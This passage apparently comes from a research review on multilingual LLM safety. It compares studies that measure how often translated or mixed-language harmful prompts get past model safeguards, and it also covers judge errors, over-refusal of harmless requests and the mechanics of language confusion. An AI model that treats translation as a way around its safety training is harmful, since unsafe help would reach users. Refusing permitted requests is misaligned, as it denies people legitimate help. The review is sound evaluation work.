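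In its own account, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data says it drew prompts from AdvBench, MultiJail and other public sets, translated them with commercial machine translation, had humans check a sample of the translations, and used an automatic judge to rate the replies. The 210,000 replies work out to about 266 prompts per model and language. The odds of an unsafe reply were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. An unsafe rate of 30% in an Indo-European language, for example, would correspond to about 41% to 45% in the other two families. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference.

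Welo Data's commercial interest does not make the figures wrong. Its publicity presents translation as a ready-made way around safeguards, while the paper is more cautious and warns about defective translations and unstable rankings.

### A much lower rate for Llama 3.1 8B

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), published a month earlier, reports a much smaller test of one open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test used 75 requests from HarmBench, another public set, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama gave no unsafe replies to the English prompts and 35 (9.3%) to the 375 prompts in the other languages.

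All 75 English replies were safe, so 9.3% is also the bypass rate as Migone defines it. The choice of denominator therefore cannot explain why this rate is less than half the lowest rate in Migone.

The five languages had between 5 and 8 unsafe replies each, too few to rank them. The rate varied more by type of request, from 4.4% for the 50 stand-alone requests to 19.2% for the 25 that came with a background passage. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between English and the other languages, but the calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are five translations of the same 75 requests. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests, though the difference between 0 unsafe replies in English and at least 5 in every other language is still hard to dismiss.

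Gaikwad also compares Llama's 9.3% with GPT-4's 79% and suggests that two more years of safety training account for the drop. The comparison is weak evidence of progress, because the models differ and the rates were calculated differently. The 9.3% is an average over languages, while the 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages. Counted that way, Llama's rate would be between 11%, if the same requests succeeded in every language, and 47%, if each succeeded in only one.

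### Why the rates differ so much

Judging replies in translation rather than in the original language can change the measured attack success rate by nearly a factor of three. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026), the attack success rate for a Claude Sonnet model's Yoruba replies was 41.9% when the judge read them directly and 14.3% when the judge read English translations of them. Translation can also raise the rate. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a judge labelled 46.6% of a sample of replies to Igbo requests as harmful in the original and 57.1% after translation. The two sets of labels agreed on only 72.4% of the replies.

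Gaikwad used a small automatic judge with one billion parameters, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. Welo Data says its judge agreed well with human experts, but high average agreement could hide errors in individual languages.

The choice of requests can matter just as much. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found an attack success rate 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The model must therefore have failed on at least 23% of the English prompts in that test, whereas it failed on none of Gaikwad's. The two tests must have used very different prompts or judging standards. Deng's team saw a similar effect with ChatGPT. On 15 prompts written to get past safeguards, its unsafe rate in low-resource languages was about 55%, compared with about 15% on the full MultiJail set. The two ChatGPT tests also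 used different languages and translators, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

Migone covered 78 low-resource languages, many of which probably have far less text than Hindi or Bengali. However, Welo Data ranks the Niger-Congo family among the riskiest, and Llama's rates in two of its languages, Swahili and Yoruba, were only 10.7% and 9.3%. A small model may also understand too little of a language to give harmful help in it. Gaikwad left out 25 copyright requests because Llama reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba.

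The differences in judging and prompts are large enough to account for the whole gap between the two studies' results, but nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same models with the same judge. Until someone does, neither 9.3% nor the range of 21.9% to 44.4% is a good estimate of how often translating a harmful request gets a model to comply in general.

### Requests that mix languages

Tests that translate the whole request leave out prompts that combine two or more languages. In an early study cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, such prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67.23% of the time and GPT-4's 40.34% of the time. More recently, *Minionese*, a benchmark covering 18 languages, compared ordinary translation, mixed languages and text written in another script, and found a different pattern of weaknesses for each.

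Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested whether refusal depends on which part of a request is translated. They picked out two phrases in each request, one specifying what the assistant should produce and one describing the harmful content. They translated one or both into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. For each model and language, they compared the refusal rates when only the first phrase was translated and when only the second was.

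With Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the difference was about 5.3 points in three of the four comparisons and half a point in the fourth. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral Small 4 showed a significant difference in Spanish of 13.7 points, or 12.1 under a second judge. GPT-5.4-mini's differences were within 2 points of zero. The effect of where a language is placed therefore seems to vary by model. The two phrases differ in length, so the amount of translated text could account for some of the effect.

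These results cover 190 of the 300 harmful requests sampled. Only 3 of the 20 requests about chemical or biological harm remained, mainly because the language model that checked the translations often returned no verdict on them. The study therefore provides little evidence about some of the most dangerous requests. Zhou and colleagues also report refusal separately from unsafe compliance, because a reply can be neither. When people checked 185 replies, both automatic judges agreed with them more often on whether a reply was a refusal than on whether it was unsafe.

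### Refusing too much

An assistant that refused every request in Yoruba would get a perfect score on all these tests but be useless to Yoruba speakers. Researchers add harmless requests, ideally worded much like the harmful ones, to detect over-refusal.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested eight open models with translated harmful requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an attack success rate of 0% in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and 1.9% in Amharic. But it refused a large share of harmless requests in every language tested, so its low rates reflect broad caution more than an ability to recognise harm. Olmo-32B complied with harmful requests far more often in some languages, with attack success rates of 26.8% in Belarusian and 17.2% in Arabic. Its rate in Amharic was only 2.8%, which is surprising for a language with so little text online.

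In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Cohere's Aya 101 had an attack success rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. Poor comprehension may explain the lower attack success rate, just as irrelevant replies reduced the number of harmful answers from Llama 2 Chat in low-resource languages. GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%).

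## Separating weak safety from bad translation and hard prompts

Aya 101's low attack success rate in Yoruba is hard to interpret because the model understood so little Yoruba. A high rate can be just as ambiguous. The assistant's safety training may be weak everywhere or only in that language, the prompts may be hard to handle safely in any language, the translation may have changed their meaning, or the judge may have misread the replies. These causes need different remedies. For example, more safety training will not fix a mistranslated test prompt.

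### A statistical model of safe replies

The Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tries to separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues gave the 315 MultiJail prompts, in ten languages, to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at four sampling settings, which control how random the replies are, making 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 scored the replies, and the researchers converted each score to safe or unsafe.

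They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that students who took a harder exam are not at a disadvantage. Here a configuration takes the place of a student, a prompt that of a question, and a safe reply that of a right answer. For configuration $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$,

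$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean:

- $\theta_j$: how safe the configuration is in English
- $\delta_{jL}$: how much safer it is in language $L$ (negative if it is less safe)
- $\beta_i$: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
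- $\gamma_L$: how much harder prompts are in language $L$ in general
- $\tau_{iL}$: how much harder this prompt is in this language than $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_L$ predict
- $\alpha_i$: how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

Suppose a configuration has $\theta = 1$ and a fairly easy prompt has $\beta = -2$, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. In English, the chance of a safe reply is $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. In a language with $\gamma = 0.5$, it is $\sigma(2.5)$, or 92%. If the prompt also has a gap $\tau$ of 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Most of the drop comes from $\tau$, which is specific to that prompt in that language, so a researcher should check the translation before attributing the drop to the language as a whole.

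The replies alone cannot determine how to divide the difficulty between $\gamma$ and $\tau$, because adding 1 to a language's $\gamma$ and subtracting 1 from all its $\tau$ values would leave every prediction unchanged. To fix the scale, the team picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps were small.

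A simulation with known gaps tested the choice of anchors. When half the prompts had gaps like those in the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors had a gap, compared with 50% for a random choice. When all the gaps ran in the same direction, the method did worse than a random choice. The individual $\tau$ values are therefore rough estimates.

The full equation ranked a safe held-out reply above an unsafe one about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple table of each prompt's average safety in each language. But the table was better at predicting the replies of a model family left out of the data.

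### Models that failed most in English

English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest in the Grok configurations that do not reason before answering, with 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models followed the expected pattern more closely and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

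The count of 22 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because different settings of the same model behaved almost identically. When each model is counted once, English was the worst language for 6 of 16, and four of those were versions of Grok. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was about 3% and Claude's was between 2.3% and 4.4%, so their gaps between languages were probably small. The evidence for a large reversal therefore comes mainly from one developer's models.

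Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety with 53 configurations, after errors forced them to drop eight Gemini ones. Again 22 failed most in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal is not just a quirk of Grok's replies to MultiJail, but it also shows that the reversal depends on the test. XSafety does not include Swahili or Javanese, the languages in which GPT models often did worst.

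MultiJail's prompts were originally written in English and might work better in that language. XSafety offers a partial check. According to *All Languages Matter*, its creators removed items tied to Chinese culture before translating the rest, so much of the set seems to have been written first in Chinese. The English versions of those items are translations, which makes English authorship a less likely explanation for the reversal there.

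### Whether the models understood the prompts

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it did not understand the prompts. To check this, the team used GPT-4.1 mini to find Grok replies that showed it had not understood the language. They then removed those replies, along with blocked requests, and recalculated the percentage of unsafe replies.

| Language | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, corrected |
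|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Bengali | 0.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Javanese | 4.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 |

Incomprehension affected 2.2% of replies across the three low-resource languages, and correcting for this changed each rate by less than a point. English remained 6 to 10 points worse than the others, so outright incomprehension cannot explain the reversal.

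Partial incomprehension is harder to rule out, because the check counted a model as understanding the prompt if its reply engaged with the topic, even if the model had missed the details. Incomprehension also varies by task. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models received a harmful request in English and then retrieved a web page in another language. Of the closed models' replies that a judge scored as safe, 9.0% mentioned difficulty with the language.

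Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, found signs of the partial kind in two small open models. They used the same prompts, including some that hide a harmful request inside a long role-play, in English and 11 other languages. With these prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 28.9% of the time in English and 56.7% in Bengali, and Qwen2.5 7B refused 18.9% in English and 60.0% in Bengali.

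Even when the models did not refuse, their replies were less harmful outside English. The average harm score, out of 100, fell from 73 to 51 for Llama and from 73 to 55 for Qwen. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the models followed the role-play less competently, which made them look safer than they were. A length limit also cut off more of the non-English replies, which could have lowered their harm scores. The limit should have had little effect on the refusal counts, because a refusal usually comes in the first few sentences.

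### Direct requests and elaborate attacks

The same two models behaved differently with short, direct questions. Llama refused 97.5% of the unsafe ones in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, but when the request came inside a role-play, it refused more often in Bengali than in English. Qwen refused unsafe questions about as often in most languages as in English, but it also refused 6.4% of harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

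*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of elaborate prompts more directly. The team, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. Professional translators prepared the Korean versions. The first set of prompts used tricks such as role-play to get past safeguards. AI judges scored each reply to these prompts by how much of the harmful content on a checklist it contained, and scores were about 10 points lower in Korean.

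The team then reduced each task to a direct request of one or two sentences and measured the compliance rate. On average, it was only 0.9 points lower in Korean, but it was 4.5 points lower for closed models and 6.0 points higher for open ones. The 10-point difference is in a harm score and the 0.9-point difference is in a compliance rate, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the elaborate prompts had become specialised, because red-teamers had repeatedly refined them against American models. Translation may make a prompt less effective if it depends on exact wording, so any test built from elaborate English attacks could make English look less safe. This explains Grok's results poorly, because MultiJail consists largely of short, direct requests.

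Readers often cannot tell which kind of prompt a test uses. Krasnodębska and colleagues found explicit reports of adversarial examples, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards, for only 30% of the datasets they reviewed.

### Mistranslation and cultural mismatch

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the sample. However, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, so poor translation is not the general reason some prompts work better in one language than another.

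A few severe translation errors still produced very large gaps. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming up a car, and a question about illegal drugs became one about medicine. The judge marked 57% of the Bengali replies to the car question as unsafe, even though the mistranslated question was harmless and the model had no reason to refuse it.

The car question also distorts one of the study's broader findings, that large gaps cluster in physical harms, such as theft and weapons, and are less common in abstract ones, such as discrimination. Of the 100 largest gaps, 18 concern theft, with an average $\tau$ of 4.02, compared with 2.17 for discrimination. But at least seven of those 18 come from the car question in different languages, and without them the theft average falls to about 2.1. Weapons still average 2.70, but fraud, which is not a physical harm, averages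 2.78, so the evidence that physical harms transfer worse is weak.

Cultural differences may explain some gaps that remain when the translation is good. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One prompt asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Without the same ratings for prompts with small gaps, we cannot tell whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high.

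Some prompts are poor safety tests in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Answering that question is not a safety failure. Gaps between languages were no larger on these ambiguous prompts than on the others, so the prompts distort overall unsafe rates more than they distort comparisons between languages.

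### Errors by the judge

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to check translations or label replies, which makes translation errors hard to separate from the judge's own errors. Al Sahili and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 12B classify each prompt as harmful or benign without seeing the same prompt in other languages. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 6.7% benign after translation. Much of that 6.7% may come from the judge's inconsistency rather than from meaning lost in translation. The judge disagreed with the datasets' own labels on 11.3% of the English prompts, and its agreement with those labels was at most 3.5 percentage points lower on the translated prompts.

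GPT-5.2, the judge in the Stanford study, agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 replies. Both evaluators had co-written the paper, and they used Google Translate to understand replies in several languages. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge, the unsafe rate for one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. AI judges also disagreed more often about replies in Javanese (16.0%) than in English (9.5%). Errors of this size could create or hide a small gap, such as DeepSeek's, but are unlikely to produce Grok's gap of nearly 10 points between English and Bengali.

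A judge that works well in English may also do worse elsewhere. Lee and colleagues measured judges by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. The panel of three AI judges that did best on the original English tasks scored 0.88 there but only 0.75 on Korean tasks set in Korea. The team chose a different panel that performed more evenly.

### Prompts written for each language

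Even a perfectly translated benchmark tests only the harms in the original. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, identifies reliance on translated English prompts as a recurring pattern. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead defines 25 categories of harm for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. For the earlier Aya red-teaming dataset, people wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and marked the harm in each as global or local.

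*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. Its 45,000 entries in 12 languages include text that originated in each language, translations, and translations adapted to the local culture. The team also checked samples translated by a language model and found errors in 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones. Automatic revision and human review reduced these figures to 12% and 3%.

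Ning and colleagues gave nine models a vulnerability score that combines unsafe replies with failures to recognise harmful text, so lower is better. They write that most models did much better in English than in other languages, but English had the best score for only four of the nine, though it was not the worst for any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.95 in English, 5.93 in Thai and 28.27 in Hungarian. It was also oversensitive to harmless text in Thai, so its good score there partly reflects general caution. DeepSeek-V3 did best in English, whereas the Stanford study found that DeepSeek did worst in English.

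This clash is hard to interpret because the entries in *LinguaSafe* differ between languages, so Claude may be less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian entries may be harder. Native prompts are better for finding the harms that speakers of a language face, while matched translations are better for comparing languages.

Some researchers have tried to keep both advantages by adapting the setting of a prompt separately from its language. Lee and colleagues moved 670 of their tasks from an American to a Korean setting and tested both settings in both languages. The Korean setting lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, less than half the effect of the Korean language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) paired literal translations with culturally adapted versions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. These designs show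 whether local details change a model's behaviour. But an adapted prompt keeps the intent of the original, so these tests can still miss harms that exist only in the other culture.

Averages over many kinds of harm can hide failures on one topic in one language too. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, which compares five European languages, Llama 3.2 was highly unsafe on questions about tax crime in Italian but not in the other languages. Italian is a high-resource language, so a shortage of training text is an unlikely explanation.

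### How the reversal fits with earlier results

The English reversal does not refute the studies that found weaker safety in low-resource languages, because those studies tested different models. GPT-4 answered under 1% of harmful English requests in the 2023 tests, so it could hardly do better in another language. Grok failed in English often enough that it could. The Stanford study used mostly small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its results may not hold for larger ones.

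The choice of languages also matters, because a model might be cautious in Bengali and still have learned almost nothing about refusal in some of the smaller languages Migone tested.

Counting only requests that got safe replies in English can also hide that a model is safer in another language. Migone's bypass rate does this, so it leaves out requests that got unsafe replies in English and safe ones in translation. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 22 of 100 requests in English and 12 in Bengali, with 7 requests getting unsafe replies in both. Of the 78 requests answered safely in English, 5 got unsafe replies in Bengali, so the bypass rate is 6.4%. This looks like a weakness in Bengali, but the rate excludes the 15 requests that got unsafe replies only in English. Reporting changes in both directions would show that the model was safer in Bengali overall.

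A language with a lower average unsafe rate may still be no safer against a persistent attacker, who needs only one unsafe reply. Zhang and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, more prompts got a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on another. If every request has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe reply, ten independent attempts at one request have about a 65% chance of getting at least one. If the model instead always fails on the same 10% of requests and never on the others, repeating a request makes no difference.

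## What happens inside a model when a reply switches language

Language confusion is easier to trace than a failure to refuse, which can have many causes that often can't be distinguished from the replies alone. A model writes one token at a time, so a switch of language begins at a specific token. Researchers can examine which other tokens the model might have written there and how the choice developed in earlier layers. In the models they have examined, a token in the right language was usually among the most probable, but a token in the wrong language had a higher probability.

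### How a model picks the next token

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the top token, which is known as greedy decoding.

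Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. In nucleus sampling, a program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top, called the nucleus, whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share $p$. It then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to draw one token at random.

Marchisio and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented example. Five tokens might follow "the quick brown", including the Chinese word for "fox". With $p$ at 0.75, each token has the following percentage chance of being drawn.

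| Next token | Score | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 66.0 | 41.8 | 32.9 |
| dog | 0.20 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.0 |
| cube | −0.10 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| Chinese word for "fox" | −0.20 | 0 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| after | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the Chinese word has about a one in six chance of being chosen. At a temperature of 0.5, the three English words above it together have 85% of the probability, so it drops out of the nucleus. Keeping the temperature at 1 but lowering $p$ to 0.7 would also exclude it.

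### Confusion points

A confusion point is a position where a model begins to switch to the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues looked for these in Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts. Five replies contained English, with nine confusion points in total. At those points the nucleus, the set of likely tokens from which the next one is sampled, held 3.56 tokens on average, compared with 1.61 at the other 1,491 positions. Entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out, averaged 1.23 at confusion points and 0.36 elsewhere. In one reply, the English word "called" had a 22% chance even though it was only the third most likely token.

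Away from the confusion points, the model was no more uncertain in the replies that went wrong than in the ten clean replies. The average nucleus was the same size in both.

The comparison uses only nine points, and its method partly guarantees the result. Where the nucleus holds a single token, the model can switch languages only if its top choice is in the wrong language, so accidental switches can happen only where the nucleus is larger. The sample may also be unusual, because a third of its replies contained English, while at the same settings only about 11% of Command R's Chinese replies failed the benchmark's automatic line or word checks.

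### What temperature can and cannot fix

If random sampling causes the switches, a lower temperature should prevent them. Command R's word-level pass rate on monolingual prompts was 97.2% at a temperature of 0 and 86.5% at 1. (The paper's text gives the rate at 1 as 83.5%, but its results for the six languages average 86.5%.) The rate was still 94.2% at 0.7, so most of the drop came above that temperature. Chinese fell from 95.9% to 74.7% and Japanese from 96.9% to 74.5%, while Arabic lost less than two points.

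The line-level rate fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 96.8%. A high temperature therefore mostly adds stray words and seldom switches whole lines into another language.

Marchisio and colleagues also tried beam search, which tracks several partial replies at once and looks for the most probable text overall. On monolingual prompts, it raised the word-level rate from 97.8% with one partial reply (equivalent to greedy decoding) to 99.0% with ten. But when an English prompt asked for another language, it lowered the line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. This drop means the model itself gave too much probability to text in the wrong language, so bad luck in sampling cannot be the main problem there.

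### When the wrong language is the top choice

The Language Confusion Gate study by Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with stray characters when Qwen3-8B translated English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. At the points where confusion occurred, the wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would still produce the error in those cases. Switching to it lowered the share of replies with intrusive Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

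But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Both percentages match whole numbers out of 141 (80 and 140), so the sample may have been small.

The two studies define confusion points differently. Marchisio's team counted positions where the model wrote an English token, while Zhang's team counted any position where a token from another language was among the candidates. The models and tasks also differ, so the findings of uncertainty in Command R and confident errors in Qwen can both be correct.

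Zhang and colleagues trace some of these errors to the last step of the calculation. The model compares its final vector of activations, $h$, with a stored vector $e_i$ for each token, and the score is

$$z_i = h \cdot e_i = \|h\|\,\|e_i\|\cos(h, e_i).$$

A token can therefore score highly because its vector aligns well with $h$ or because the vector is long. If $h$ has length 10, a Thai token whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.30 with $h$ scores 3.0. A Chinese token whose vector has length 1.2 and a cosine of 0.28 scores 3.36, even though it is less aligned with $h$.

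In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.61% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in the remaining scripts. This bias cannot explain mixing between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages tend to have long vectors.

### The Language Confusion Gate

Since a suitable token is nearly always available, Zhang and colleagues built a filter that removes unsuitable ones without retraining the model. It sorts the vocabulary into four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. The paper calls the last family "low-resource", but it is defined by script and includes Korean and Russian. At each step, the gate works as follows:

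1. A small neural network reads the model's final vector and predicts which families the next token may come from.
2. If a token that the system could draw belongs to a forbidden family, the gate removes that family from the candidates.
3. The gate never removes symbols or the "low-resource" family, and it always allows the family of the last token that was not a symbol.
4. If none of the model's likeliest tokens belongs to a permitted family, the gate does nothing.
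5. The system draws from the remaining tokens as usual.

The network learned from the model's own predictions, so nobody had to label the right language by hand. For about 78,000 texts in over 200 languages, the researchers divided each token's score by the length of its vector, then recorded which families appeared among the top candidates. They trained the network to predict those families.

The table shows the percentage of translations with intrusive characters, before and after adding the gate.

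| Model | Chinese or Japanese | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

Translation quality, measured automatically, stayed the same or rose slightly. Without the correction for vector length, Llama's rate of Latin intrusions fell only to 5.7%.

The gate also blocks some legitimate language mixing. It would have allowed 86.7% of the uses of English that people judged natural in Qwen3-8B's translations. Among sentences whose reference translations contained Latin characters, the share of Qwen's translations containing them fell from 46.3% to 25.9% with the gate.

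The gate works by script, so it can't stop an English word in a Spanish reply. It is also unlikely to help with the older failure in which Llama 3 answered Korean questions entirely in English. The gate learns to allow English when all the model's top candidates are English, and it must allow another English word once one has appeared.

### Whether English-heavy models think in English

The final scores don't show how the ranking of tokens changed from layer to layer, so researchers use the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into token probabilities, and the lens applies the same conversion to the vectors in earlier layers.

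*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to read Llama 2's next-word predictions at each layer. Each prompt had one obvious next word, chosen to be a single token in both Chinese and English. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur". In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word, "flower", rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it later and dominated only in the last five layers.

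Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama's middle layers hold abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The lens can express a vector only as tokens, so even a concept not tied to any language would come out as a word, probably an English one in a model trained mostly on English. Another reading is that Llama translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

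Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger claim that models make their key decisions in a space shaped by English. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual of the four, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for grammatical words such as articles and prepositions. If a model drafted whole sentences in English and then translated them, English versions of the grammatical words should appear too.

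Schut and colleagues also intervened in the models using steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations, such as those for sentences about animals and those for unrelated sentences. Adding it to the model's activations pushes the model's writing towards that topic. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing in.

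This is better evidence than the lens because it shows that activations derived from English can change non-English text. But the models may represent topics more cleanly in English, the most common language in their training data. That would make English vectors work better even if the underlying concepts weren't tied to any language.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems in 11 languages. They tracked how highly each layer ranked the correct number, which is the same in every language, and found that its rank changed from layer to layer in very similar ways across languages. Activations for high-resource languages (by their grouping, Spanish, German, French, Russian and Chinese) were closer to those for English than activations for Swahili or Telugu were. German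 activations were almost equally close to English ones whether the model solved the problem or got it wrong.

Liu and colleagues describe this as an English-centred pathway, but the similar paths are equally consistent with a shared method of calculation. They acknowledge that relatedness between languages may also contribute to the similarity. They compared closeness to English with average closeness to the other languages. That average includes Swahili and Telugu, so closeness to English could exceed it even if English were no more central than Spanish or German.

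On balance, English has a privileged place in the middle layers of English-heavy models, but saying that they "think in English" overstates what these experiments found. On either view, the last layers have to turn something close to English into the user's language, and language confusion can occur when that step fails.

### Failures in the last layers

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for that failure in Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when prompted in another language. They first tested how much the confusion point, where the switch begins, affects the rest of the reply. Whenever the model switched language, they replaced the first wrong token with the one a multilingually tuned version of Llama would have written, then let the original model continue.

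The replacement raised the average line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, with increases from 11% to 62% in Vietnamese and from 23% to 45% in Korean. A single token was often enough to keep the whole reply in the right language, because each new token depends on the text so far. Many replies still went wrong, while the tuned version itself had a pass rate of 96.8%.

Nie and colleagues then examined the ten most likely tokens at each layer for Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the reply later switched language. In successful replies, tokens in the user's language overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but this did not happen at confusion points.

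The researchers used the tuned lens, which adds a trained step to the logit lens so that each layer's reading matches the model's final output. Wendler's team had avoided this tool because it could hide the model's use of English in intermediate layers before it gives a Chinese answer. English showed up in the middle layers anyway, which strengthens that part of the finding. The contrast in the last layers is less surprising, since those layers must produce the token the model writes.

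### Switching off 100 neurons

To find what pushes the model towards English, Nie and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the wrong token. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers, which have 14,336 neurons each. For each of 14 languages other than English, the researchers then chose 100 neurons, set them to zero, and measured the share of lines in the right language.

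| How they chose the 100 neurons | Lines in the right language (%) |
|---|---|
| No neurons switched off | 35.7 |
| Most often among the top 300 for a prompt | 35.8 |
| Highest total score | 67.1 |
| Largest fall in score after multilingual tuning | 77.8 |

The first method had no effect, so a neuron can be active at confusion points without causing them. The best method picked neurons that mattered much less in the multilingually tuned Llama. Switching these neurons off changed the language of the replies, so they must contribute to the English bias.

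The tuned model averages about 98%. The edited model comes within five points of it in Portuguese and Italian, but reaches only 57% in Turkish, 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean. These figures do not support Nie and colleagues' claim that the edited model is on par with the tuned one for most languages.

The side effects were small on average. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, though in Vietnamese it fell from 46% to 37%. The edit has limited practical use because choosing the neurons requires a tuned model that already does better, but it does provide evidence about where the problem lies.

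### Available but outweighed

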